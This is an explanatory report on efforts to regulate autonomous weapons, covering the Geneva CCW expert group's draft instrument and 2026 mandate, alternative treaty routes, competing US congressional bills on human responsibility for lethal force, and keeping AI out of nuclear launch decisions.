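For more than a decade, diplomats in Geneva have discussed whether weapons should be allowed to find and attack targets on their own. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Most of its rules are in five protocols, each covering one category, such as blinding lasers or explosive remnants of war. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be a sixth protocol, the first since 2003.

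The convention has 128 parties, which take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The states that own the weapons keep taking part because they cannot be outvoted, but this also means they must agree to every restriction on themselves. The consensus rule can disrupt even routine business. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, reports that the parties' 2025 annual meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

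### From informal talks to a draft

The parties decided in 2013 to hold informal talks on autonomous weapons, and the talks began the following year. In 2016 they replaced these with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. The main ones are that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not legally binding and do not require human control. They call only for whatever "human-machine interaction" keeps a weapon's use lawful.

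A review conference in 2021 failed to go further. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the states opposed to a ban. In 2023 the parties gave the experts a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). In diplomatic language, an instrument is any formal document that states agree on, binding or not. The experts therefore had to draft the possible contents of a treaty without committing the states to adopt one.

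Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the talks and kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as they went on. The group discussed it over thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. The group officially adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. However, In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock" on the last evening, and Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, says the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day.

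### What the draft contains

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), sets out the elements in five parts. The September 2026 report covers the same topics, but delegates weakened some of its wording before adopting it.

The definition covers a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A provisional version from November 2024, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes, had "identify and/or select". A weapon that chose among targets a human had already identified would have met the older wording but might not meet the newer one. A weapon can still meet the definition if an operator only sets the parameters of the target.

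In den Bosch read a further explanation into the record on 4 September, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. If a crew finds a tank column, chooses it as the target and sends a drone against it, the column is a specific group. If the crew sends the drone to look for tanks in a valley, the drone counts as autonomous. Decision-support systems fall outside the definition because a human formally chooses the target. A cabinet that bombed a convoy on a machine's recommendation would therefore have no duties under this text, however little its ministers understood.

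The next provisions prohibit states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. They also prohibit using autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as that law requires, or using them to attack civilians.

Weapons that pass these tests face restrictions. States should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. The system should not be able to make significant changes to its mission without human involvement, including by learning during use. It should also be possible to deactivate the system in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

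These restrictions are the draft's explanation of its central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The text says such control is "needed" for lawful use, but introduces the measures with "should". Diplomats choose carefully between "should" and "must", and "should" leaves states free to secure control in some other way. "Context-appropriate" also gives states flexibility. Some is sensible, since an air-defence gun on a warship in empty sea may need little supervision and a drone over a city a great deal, but each state would judge for itself what its context requires.

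Under the accountability section, states and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about these weapons. States must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of command, and must have ways to investigate possible violations. They should also train personnel, provide understandable interfaces, and take measures against automation bias.

Of the four things a law can demand of a human, the draft is firmest on accountability for the weapon. It does not require a human to decide on each attack, and it accepts a self-destruct mechanism in place of a human who can stop one. The September changes weakened the demand for explanation most. A July draft had required that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped all four words after Russia, the United States and others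 insisted on changes. The final version also dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. These cuts weaken the accountability provisions too, even if the wording of those provisions looks much the same, because an officer can hardly account for a strike if the weapon left no record of why it happened.

The text still requires that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, as In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that month, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This preserves part of the same idea, but it concerns what a commander knows before an attack and is much less useful to an investigator afterwards. Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, the Women's International League for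 Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported.

### The two tiers and the Red Cross

Diplomats use the term "two-tier" for the approach of banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It is appealing because states do not have to agree on whether autonomy in weapons is acceptable in general. States that want a total ban get some prohibitions, and those that already own automated missile defences can keep them.

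The most important question is what the first tier covers. In the draft, it covers weapons that cannot be used lawfully under existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants it to cover more. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiation but proposed two additions.

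One proposed rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. A machine could attack a tank, but not a target chosen because it matched the profile of a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects these weapons to spread to armed groups and to police forces, which may legally use lethal force only as a last resort.

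The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Armies may lawfully attack a civilian object while the enemy is using it for military purposes, but its status can change quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon arrives. If the trucks in the cabinet's convoy were civilian vehicles carrying missiles for one night, this rule would put them off limits to an autonomous weapon, though a human could still order a strike on them.

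Both rules rest on predictions about error, not on the claim that machines are incapable of respecting human dignity. An inspector or a court could apply either rule more easily than the term "context-appropriate". But the rules have drawbacks. The first would still let machines kill people inside military objects, since a tank usually has a crew. It would also forbid a sentry gun that fires on its own at soldiers storming a base, even if no civilians live for miles around. A government that expects to be outnumbered may well want that gun. Earlier versions of the draft included the restriction to objects military by nature, but it had been removed by July.

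### Whether existing law is enough

The states that resist a treaty mostly agree that humans should keep control of weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is important for complying with the law, according to the United Nations transcript. But it wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It sees no convincing argument for new restrictions because, in its view, humanitarian law already applies in full. It also thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, a view close to Arkin's.

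Türkiye joined the consensus on the report only after putting its reservations on record. It held that the references to control and human judgement create no standards beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. It also held that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, and it wanted nothing in the report to require states to share source code or training data.

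The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. When it voted against a broader General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2025, it warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Israel has likewise argued that existing law is adequate, and voted with the United States and Russia again in 2026. India's position is less clear, since it opposed a ban in 2021 but was not among the five states that voted against negotiations in October 2026.

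There are good arguments that existing law suffices. Its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions before an attack, apply to all weapons, even future ones. A machine that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer is already unlawful to use in a village. A new treaty might also lock in a definition that engineers will soon make obsolete.

Existing law requires the people who plan and decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If a drone finds its target an hour after launch, the commander has not verified that particular target, and lawyers disagree about whether checking the drone beforehand is enough. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a working paper by Sari (2026) of the University of Exeter, is entirely about what this duty requires. While experts are still working out how the rule applies, relying on existing law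 alone mostly means that each army will apply its own interpretation.

States are also not all bound by the same existing law. The most detailed treaty rules on precautions and on reviewing new weapons are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have never ratified. Türkiye stressed this in September and insisted that every "must" in the report applied to it only as far as its own obligations went. Austria argues for a treaty mainly on the grounds that legal clarity is needed to avoid "a myriad of national approaches".

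The convention's own history also counts against the sceptics. In 1995 its parties banned blinding lasers specifically, rather than relying on the general rule against unnecessary suffering. They did so before any army had used the lasers widely, and soldiers have had a simple rule to follow ever since. The other argument for a treaty now is that limits are easier to agree on before armies have built their plans around a weapon, and campaigners already cite reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

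### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

By autumn 2026 most parties to the convention favoured negotiating a treaty. In September 2025 a group of 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention. Halfway through the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots put the number of states supporting a treaty at 98, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

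On 29 October, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted to call for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. The count overstates support for a treaty because "an instrument" need not be binding, so a state could vote for the resolution while hoping for guidelines.

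There were two proposals before the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of thirty days over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, described Schialer's plan as a test of the convention's credibility.

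The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over procedure. Russia blocked the agenda, after diplomats had predicted that it would object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. The most detailed account of what followed is again by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He traces the mandate through these versions:

| When | Wording under discussion |
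|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft due by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
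| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his sources for the last night are mostly unnamed. His claim that Russia's delegates said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind comes from reports in the corridors. The Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) confirms that the parties will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Both accounts describe pressure from Russia and the United States, but Løvold writes that Russia made the final objections.

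Campaigners treated the change of verb as a defeat, but it may be the least important of the changes. States have produced treaties under mandates to "elaborate" before. In 2019, on Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and adopted the finished treaty five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate first lost the word "protocol", which would have required a legally binding result, and then "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have required the result to set limits. A set of voluntary guidelines would now fulfil the Geneva mandate.

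The new mandate still goes slightly further than the previous one. The experts had been formulating elements of an instrument, and the parties are now to produce the instrument itself by a set date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short. The mandate does not oblige Russia or the United States to accept a text in 2028 that they would have refused in 2026, and under the consensus rule either can block one.

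### Routes outside the convention

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, argued in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "we must take the issue elsewhere". One option is the General Assembly, where states can adopt a treaty by vote, without consensus. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3.

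Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have no finished text to take to the General Assembly, so they would first have to persuade it to open negotiations. The 163 votes for October's resolution are not evidence that it would agree, because the resolution called for negotiations inside the convention. Britain and China stressed the value of that forum in September, and Russia called discussions elsewhere counterproductive. Some governments may have voted yes because the convention gives the big military powers a veto.

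The other route is a treaty negotiated outside the convention by the states that want one. In 1996 the convention's parties agreed to restrict landmines without banning anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited any state that wanted a ban to negotiate one, and the treaty was ready the next year. Norway started similar talks on cluster munitions, which led to a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined either treaty.

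Both treaties nevertheless affected states outside them. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for about three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, although it never joined the ban. In 2011 it backed a weaker protocol on cluster munitions within the convention, but states that had already accepted the stricter treaty helped to defeat the protocol. A treaty on autonomous weapons could work the same way, and the states negotiating it would not need Russia's consent to include the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people. Parties could also refuse to export components or to host an ally's autonomous weapons, which might matter a good deal within NATO.

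War has exposed the limits of this restraint. Russia has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine, and the United States has sent Ukraine both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty. They had followed it for years, but decided to leave when they thought that a neighbour outside the treaty might invade. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would come under more strain, because a state that renounces them may fear defeat by faster opponents, not just the loss of one way to defend a field.

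Compliance would also be harder to check than with landmines, which inspectors can recognise and count as a state destroys them. A drone that needs a human's approval for each attack may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could quickly remove the need for approval. To find out which kind carried out a strike, investigators would need reliable logs from an army with every reason to withhold them. A treaty among willing states would therefore need something like the traceability requirement that was dropped from the September report.

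States can take some useful steps without a treaty. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* objects to reducing the debate to whether to negotiate one. The draft already encourages states to share how they review new weapons, and allies could agree on common tests or on what a weapon must record. Such arrangements are quicker to make than a treaty but easier to abandon. They would probably improve the conduct of armies that already want to be careful.

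The armies that worry campaigners most include those of the United States and Russia. A treaty that their governments did not join would create no legal duty for their commanders, though it would change the political consequences of using autonomous weapons and perhaps the supply of parts. Unless these governments accept a binding text in 2028, any specific limits on their commanders' use of autonomous weapons will have to come from national law and military policy.

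## United States bills requiring human responsibility for autonomous weapons

The United States regulates its autonomous weapons mainly through Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense policy that the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. In 2026, after a contract dispute between the department and the AI company Anthropic drew attention to this policy, members of Congress introduced at least six bills to write limits on military AI into law. Most of the bills hold that humans must stay responsible for the use of force, but they differ on who would be responsible, for what, and how easily the department could avoid the duty.

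### The directive and its waiver

Under the directive, weapons must be designed to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander can therefore assess the area, launch the weapon and let it find its own targets.

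The standard has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In practice, the directive protects human judgment mostly through procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the armed forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. If there is an urgent military need, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

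Congress has gradually demanded more information about this process. Its defence act for 2024 required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the 2025 act added yearly reports on approvals and waivers until the end of 2029. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the department to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

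Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress should also hear when a waiver lasts longer than planned, since an open-ended one could otherwise last for years without scrutiny. Even with that change, the committees may learn of a waiver when the weapon is already in combat, and section 1061 gives them no power to revoke it.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a national security memorandum that gave Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Kelly, Coons-Reed, Schiff and Beyer bills examined below, and both committees' drafts of the 2027 defence act, predate that deadline. The memorandum also orders a yearly review, partly to ensure that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This aim differs from preserving human judgment, because a drone that carries out every order respects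 the chain of command even if the commander hardly thinks about the orders.

Hegseth had already told the department in a January strategy that "speed wins", and had treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. A legislator who wanted a requirement for human judgment to outlast such changes of emphasis had good reason to put it in a statute, which only another statute can change.

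### What "ultimate human responsibility" means

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a more detailed standard in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The department would have to design and use autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The bill defines this as the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency" in three ways:

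1. to understand the weapon's operational context, through training and suitable design;
2. "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system";
3. to ensure that it complies with American and international law, including the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

Despite its name, this definition lists abilities and does not make any particular person responsible. It resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control, but omits their condition that somebody must understand they may be blamed. The bill does more to ensure that people can stop a weapon and explain what it did than to establish who is responsible for it.

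Six design duties follow from the definition. The weapon must let operators supervise it, let them intervene or terminate an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. It must give operators enough information about its status and "decision logic" to oversee it. It must record how it selected targets and what its operators did, in enough detail for a later review. It must also comply with the law and department policy.

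Kelly's bill would also require the department to test regularly whether operators can still identify targets, assess threats and carry out attacks by hand. This would partly address Schwarz's worry about operators losing their abilities, although practice at identifying targets may do little for moral judgment. Operators could also report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal.

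The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the department fields it. The director runs the Pentagon's testing office, which is separate from the offices that buy weapons. Certification would include an independent "red team" that tries to manipulate the weapon under jamming and other realistic conditions. The department would also have to retest the weapon after any significant software update, which is sensible because an update can change how it behaves. The testing office may lack the capacity for this work, as the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

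Finally, Kelly's bill would set up a central repository of incidents, modelled where practicable on airline and pilot reporting systems. It would cover failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses, including cases where a system selected the wrong target but nobody fired. These records would show how often machines go wrong in real operations, which could provide some of the evidence needed to support Arkin's case for autonomous weapons. The public would see little of it, because the briefings to the defence committees would be classified.

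### What the qualifiers leave enforceable

All six design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", a common phrase in American statutes. The department would still be in breach if it could fit an abort control at reasonable cost but preferred not to. But any dispute would be about what is practicable, and the department knows far more about that than anyone who might challenge it.

A second qualifier weakens the requirements more. The duties on supervision, intervention and manual control under jamming apply only "when appropriate given system design", so the design determines whether the requirements meant to constrain it apply. For example, a manufacturer might build a missile without a radio receiver because a receiver adds weight and gives the enemy something to attack. An abort control would then hardly be appropriate, and the department could comply with the duty even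 though nobody could stop the missile it bought.

The certification clause may be stricter. The director has to certify that the weapon "allows for ultimate human responsibility", which is defined to include the ability to supervise, intervene or terminate, "thereby guaranteeing human responsibility when appropriate given system design". It is unclear whether the last five words limit the ability itself or only the guarantee that is supposed to follow from it. If they limit the ability, the director could approve the missile without a receiver. If they limit only the guarantee, the director should probably refuse. Even then, the "or" in the definition leaves room to argue that one of the listed abilities is enough, even if the operator can only watch the weapon and not stop it.

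The second qualifier does not apply to the duties to inform operators, keep records and obey the law, so these are probably the most enforceable of the six. An inspector can check whether a log exists and whether an outsider can reconstruct an attack from it. On record-keeping, the bill would require more than the final text of the Geneva talks, which no longer called for weapons to be traceable.

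Kelly's bill contains no penalties and gives no one the right to sue, and American courts are reluctant to review military decisions anyway. Enforcement would depend mostly on Congress, which can question officials and withhold money, and on a testing director being willing to refuse a certificate.

Legislators have serious reasons to use flexible wording. Jamming is common in modern war, and a strong enough jammer disables any weapon that must stay in contact with its operator. A ship under attack by many missiles at once has seconds to respond, and its defences fire at objects rather than people. Kelly therefore included a clause protecting interceptors "where human supervision remains part of the operational design". Legislators also cannot foresee every weapon that engineers will build. Basumallik and colleagues warn that detailed rules may be too rigid or become outdated, and suggest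 that the rules expire after a year or two so that Congress must review them.

Most of these reasons, though, support specific exceptions. Congress can exempt missile defence, or let the department apply for exemptions for unforeseen weapons, and keep the duty for everything else. The phrase "when appropriate given system design" could exempt any weapon the department decides to build.

### Three other ways to write the duty

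Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, both senior Democrats on defence, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June. The bill would make it Defense Department policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while maintaining "continuous and rigorous human oversight". It sorts autonomous weapons into two levels. A level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails to work as designed, and a level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk.

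The bill calls these levels "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is odd because they describe how dangerous a weapon is, not how much judgment anyone has to exercise. A weapon must pass the same reviews whatever its level. A later clause prohibits autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill's firmest rule on autonomous weapons therefore seems to depend on the same vague phrase as the directive.

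The bill would require the under secretary for research and engineering to verify each weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The first review would include checking whether the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input. Each verification would last three years and also cover substantially similar weapons. However, the bill would require only one approver instead of the directive's three. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to be consulted, but only before fielding, and the under secretary for policy would have no required role.

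Coons and Reed exempt ten categories from their policy and reviews, including mines and supervised defences against incoming missiles. The tenth exemption, a version of Arkin's argument, would cover a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the secretary of defense finds it safer and more reliable for its intended use than the supervised alternatives. The department that wants the weapon would therefore make the comparison. The secretary must notify the defence committees, and the exemption fails if any of them objects within 30 days.

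That would give Congress much more power than section 1061 does, but courts might strike it down. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a single chamber of Congress cannot overrule an executive decision by its own vote, and a single committee presumably has an even weaker claim to that power.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require the department to identify a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements. The commander would be accountable regardless of how much AI contributed, and would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The weapon's records would have to include the commander's actions. Three senior officials would still have to approve most autonomous weapons jointly, and a material change to a weapon's algorithms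 would require a new review.

The designated commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon, who could be a general in charge of a whole theatre of war. A general cannot examine thousands of attacks one by one, so she would presumably approve classes of them. She would then answer for a bad strike much as the navy captain in Filler's example answers for a collision that happens while he is asleep. Holding her responsible is defensible if she could set limits in advance or refuse to use the weapon. But a major who had trained with the drone might be better placed to exercise the judgment the bill requires.

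Schiff's definition of an autonomous weapon is also wider. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement, while Kelly, Coons and Reed use "select and engage". Read literally, the "or" could extend the definition to a missile that homes in on a target a pilot chose. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

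The four-page *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, by Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, would set a standard of "human command responsibility". The department would have to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force. Decisions to use a system for an intentionally lethal purpose would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Baum and Laux argue that overseeing a process and being part of it differ in kind, but the bill would accept either.

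Beyer's most original clause would, for five years, require commanders or operators to verify any target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This addresses the problem of a cabinet that learns everything about a convoy from one system, which the Kelly, Coons-Reed and Schiff bills address less directly. Beyer's bill exempts missile defence and other systems that intercept incoming weapons. It also requires a report on how far the new rules have delayed or prevented the use of force, which would help replace guesses about the drawbacks of human checks with evidence.

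### The two committee texts

Bills like these seldom pass alone. Their best chance is usually to be included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill and one of the few that Congress treats as essential. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 act on 10 June 2026. The draft largely follows Coons and Reed's bill, which the Republican majority accepted, and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's addition as an attempt to keep human authority over lethal force.

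The Senate text requires both that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that weapons enable commanders and operators to exercise ultimate human responsibility. The Arms Control Association's summary also lists supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a manual fallback, monitoring data, records of target selection and an incident repository. The committee prohibited AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals, including one by Elissa Slotkin of Michigan.

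Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate text does not directly address the directive's waiver. If the statute sets a minimum and has no exception for urgent need, the deputy secretary may no longer be able to waive the corresponding parts of the directive, though a department at war would probably argue that the deputy secretary still can.

The House committee gave the department more freedom. A May subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gave the secretary a year to revise the directive. It listed subjects the new policy must cover, such as "realistic and combat-effective requirements" for operators to intervene, but mostly let the department decide what the policy would say about them. A later version also required the policy to "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force" and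 include procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible.

The word "existing" limits what this provision adds, since it protects only the responsibility commanders already have. The House text is fairly ambitious in scope, however. It covers software that recommends targets or materially influences decisions to use force, even if a human formally decides. The Geneva draft does not cover such decision-support systems.

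### A jammed drone under each wording

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a square of countryside, ten kilometres on each side, for two hours and destroy any mobile rocket launcher it finds. Nobody has picked out a particular launcher. Ten minutes after take-off, the enemy jams the radio link, so the operator can no longer see what the drone sees or call it back. Half an hour later, the drone's software classifies a lorry as a launcher.

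| Wording | May the drone fire? |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Probably, if the weapon has passed senior review or has a waiver. The commander exercised judgment in choosing the area, the time and the type of target. |
| Kelly | Probably, if the testing director has certified it. Nobody can supervise or stop it, but the department can argue that neither is appropriate for a drone built to hunt without a link. |
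| Coons and Reed | Probably only with an exemption. The search has limits of time and area, but nobody can monitor the drone or switch it off. |
| Schiff | No. A drone that loses contact may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. |
| Beyer | Probably not during the first five years, because nobody can check the lorry against a second source. |
| House committee | Yes, unless the department's own revised policy forbids it. The policy must provide a way to identify the responsible commander. |
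| Senate committee | Unclear. The drone would need a manual fallback, and the answer depends on how strictly the department has to provide one. |

The manual fallback requirement is awkward because it calls for human control when the radio cannot provide it. Engineers could add a second link, such as the optical fibre that many drones in Ukraine trail behind them, but fibre limits range and can snag or break. They could also program the drone to hold its fire and fly home, which would be safe but would not be manual control.

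Under Beyer's bill, the answer depends on what "target" means. If the target is the particular lorry, the drone must not fire. If it is the launchers that intelligence officers believe are somewhere in the square, the commander could comply by checking a satellite photograph before take-off. The first reading fits the clause's purpose better, because a photograph of the area does not show whether the drone has classified the lorry correctly.

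Schiff's rule is the clearest because an engineer can build a drone to follow it and a tester can check the result by switching on a jammer. The 2012 version of the directive contained almost the same rule, but only for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a human has already selected. Schiff would extend it to autonomous weapons. But an enemy would know in advance that it could disarm every drone within range of its transmitter. An army that expected constant jamming might buy more artillery instead, which would not necessarily be safer for people living in the square.

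As a compromise, Congress could allow a jammed drone to fire only at objects that are military by nature, such as rocket launchers, and only in areas that the commander has good reason to believe are almost empty of civilians. The Red Cross would still let autonomous weapons attack such objects. None of the wordings in the table sets these limits. Schiff comes closest, with a rule that missile defences would lose their exemption from advance review if they covered densely populated areas.

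If the lorry turns out to have been carrying milk, investigators will want to know why the drone attacked it. They can recover the log from a drone that returns to base, but many armed drones destroy themselves when they hit the target, and one that has lost its radio link cannot transmit its records first. Under Kelly's bill, the department could reply that it kept records to the maximum extent practicable. Schiff's bill requires records without that qualifier, so using a jammed single-use drone might breach it even if an operator had chosen the target. Schiff's bill would at least make a named officer answerable for the attack, though without the log she could say little about why the software mistook a milk lorry for a launcher.

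### The bill of December 2026

The two committees reported their defence bills on 15 June, as *S. 4784* in the Senate and *H. R. 8800* in the House. The disputes over them were mainly about issues other than autonomous weapons. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July to protest the war in Iran. The House passed its own on 22 July by 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. In October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still calling for "robust guardrails" on military AI in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

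The 8 December text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, was a bill for introduction in the House, not yet a law. Its titles on procurement and research treat autonomy largely as something for the armed forces to acquire. Section 113 concerns standards for autonomous defences against small drones, and section 226 autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. The House committee had put its update of Directive 3000.09 in the title on cyberspace.

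The committees' clauses bind the department only if they become law. A clause that only repeated "appropriate levels of human judgment" would still prevent the department from dropping that standard on its own. But without a definition, the department would largely decide what the standard requires when a drone loses its radio link.

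## Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons

Governments agree more readily about keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions than about limiting any other military use of AI. The American and Chinese presidents have jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Democrats and Republicans in Congress have sponsored the same bill to require it. The stakes are part of the reason, since nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. Another reason is that a president who promises to make the launch decision personally gives up very little, and presumably never wanted software to make it. By contrast, an army that gives up autonomous drones may lose a battle to one that kept them.

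However, the agreement covers only the decision to launch, which is one moment in a process that involves many people and computers. AI could change the outcome most before that decision.

### From sensor to launch

A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half as long. After officers detect the launch and check the signals, the president may have less than ten minutes to respond. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the secretary of defense can veto the order.

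| Step | What happens now | What AI could do | Would a ban on AI in the launch "decision" cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missiles | Separate missiles from background noise | No |
| Warning | Officers judge whether the signals show a real launch | Classify the signals and raise the alarm | No |
| Assessment | Commanders estimate the size of the attack and how sure they are of it | Combine all the data into one estimate | No |
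| Advice | Military advisers present options from prepared war plans | Rank the options, choose targets, predict the enemy's reply | Probably not |
| Order | The president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code | Choose the option or issue the order | Yes |
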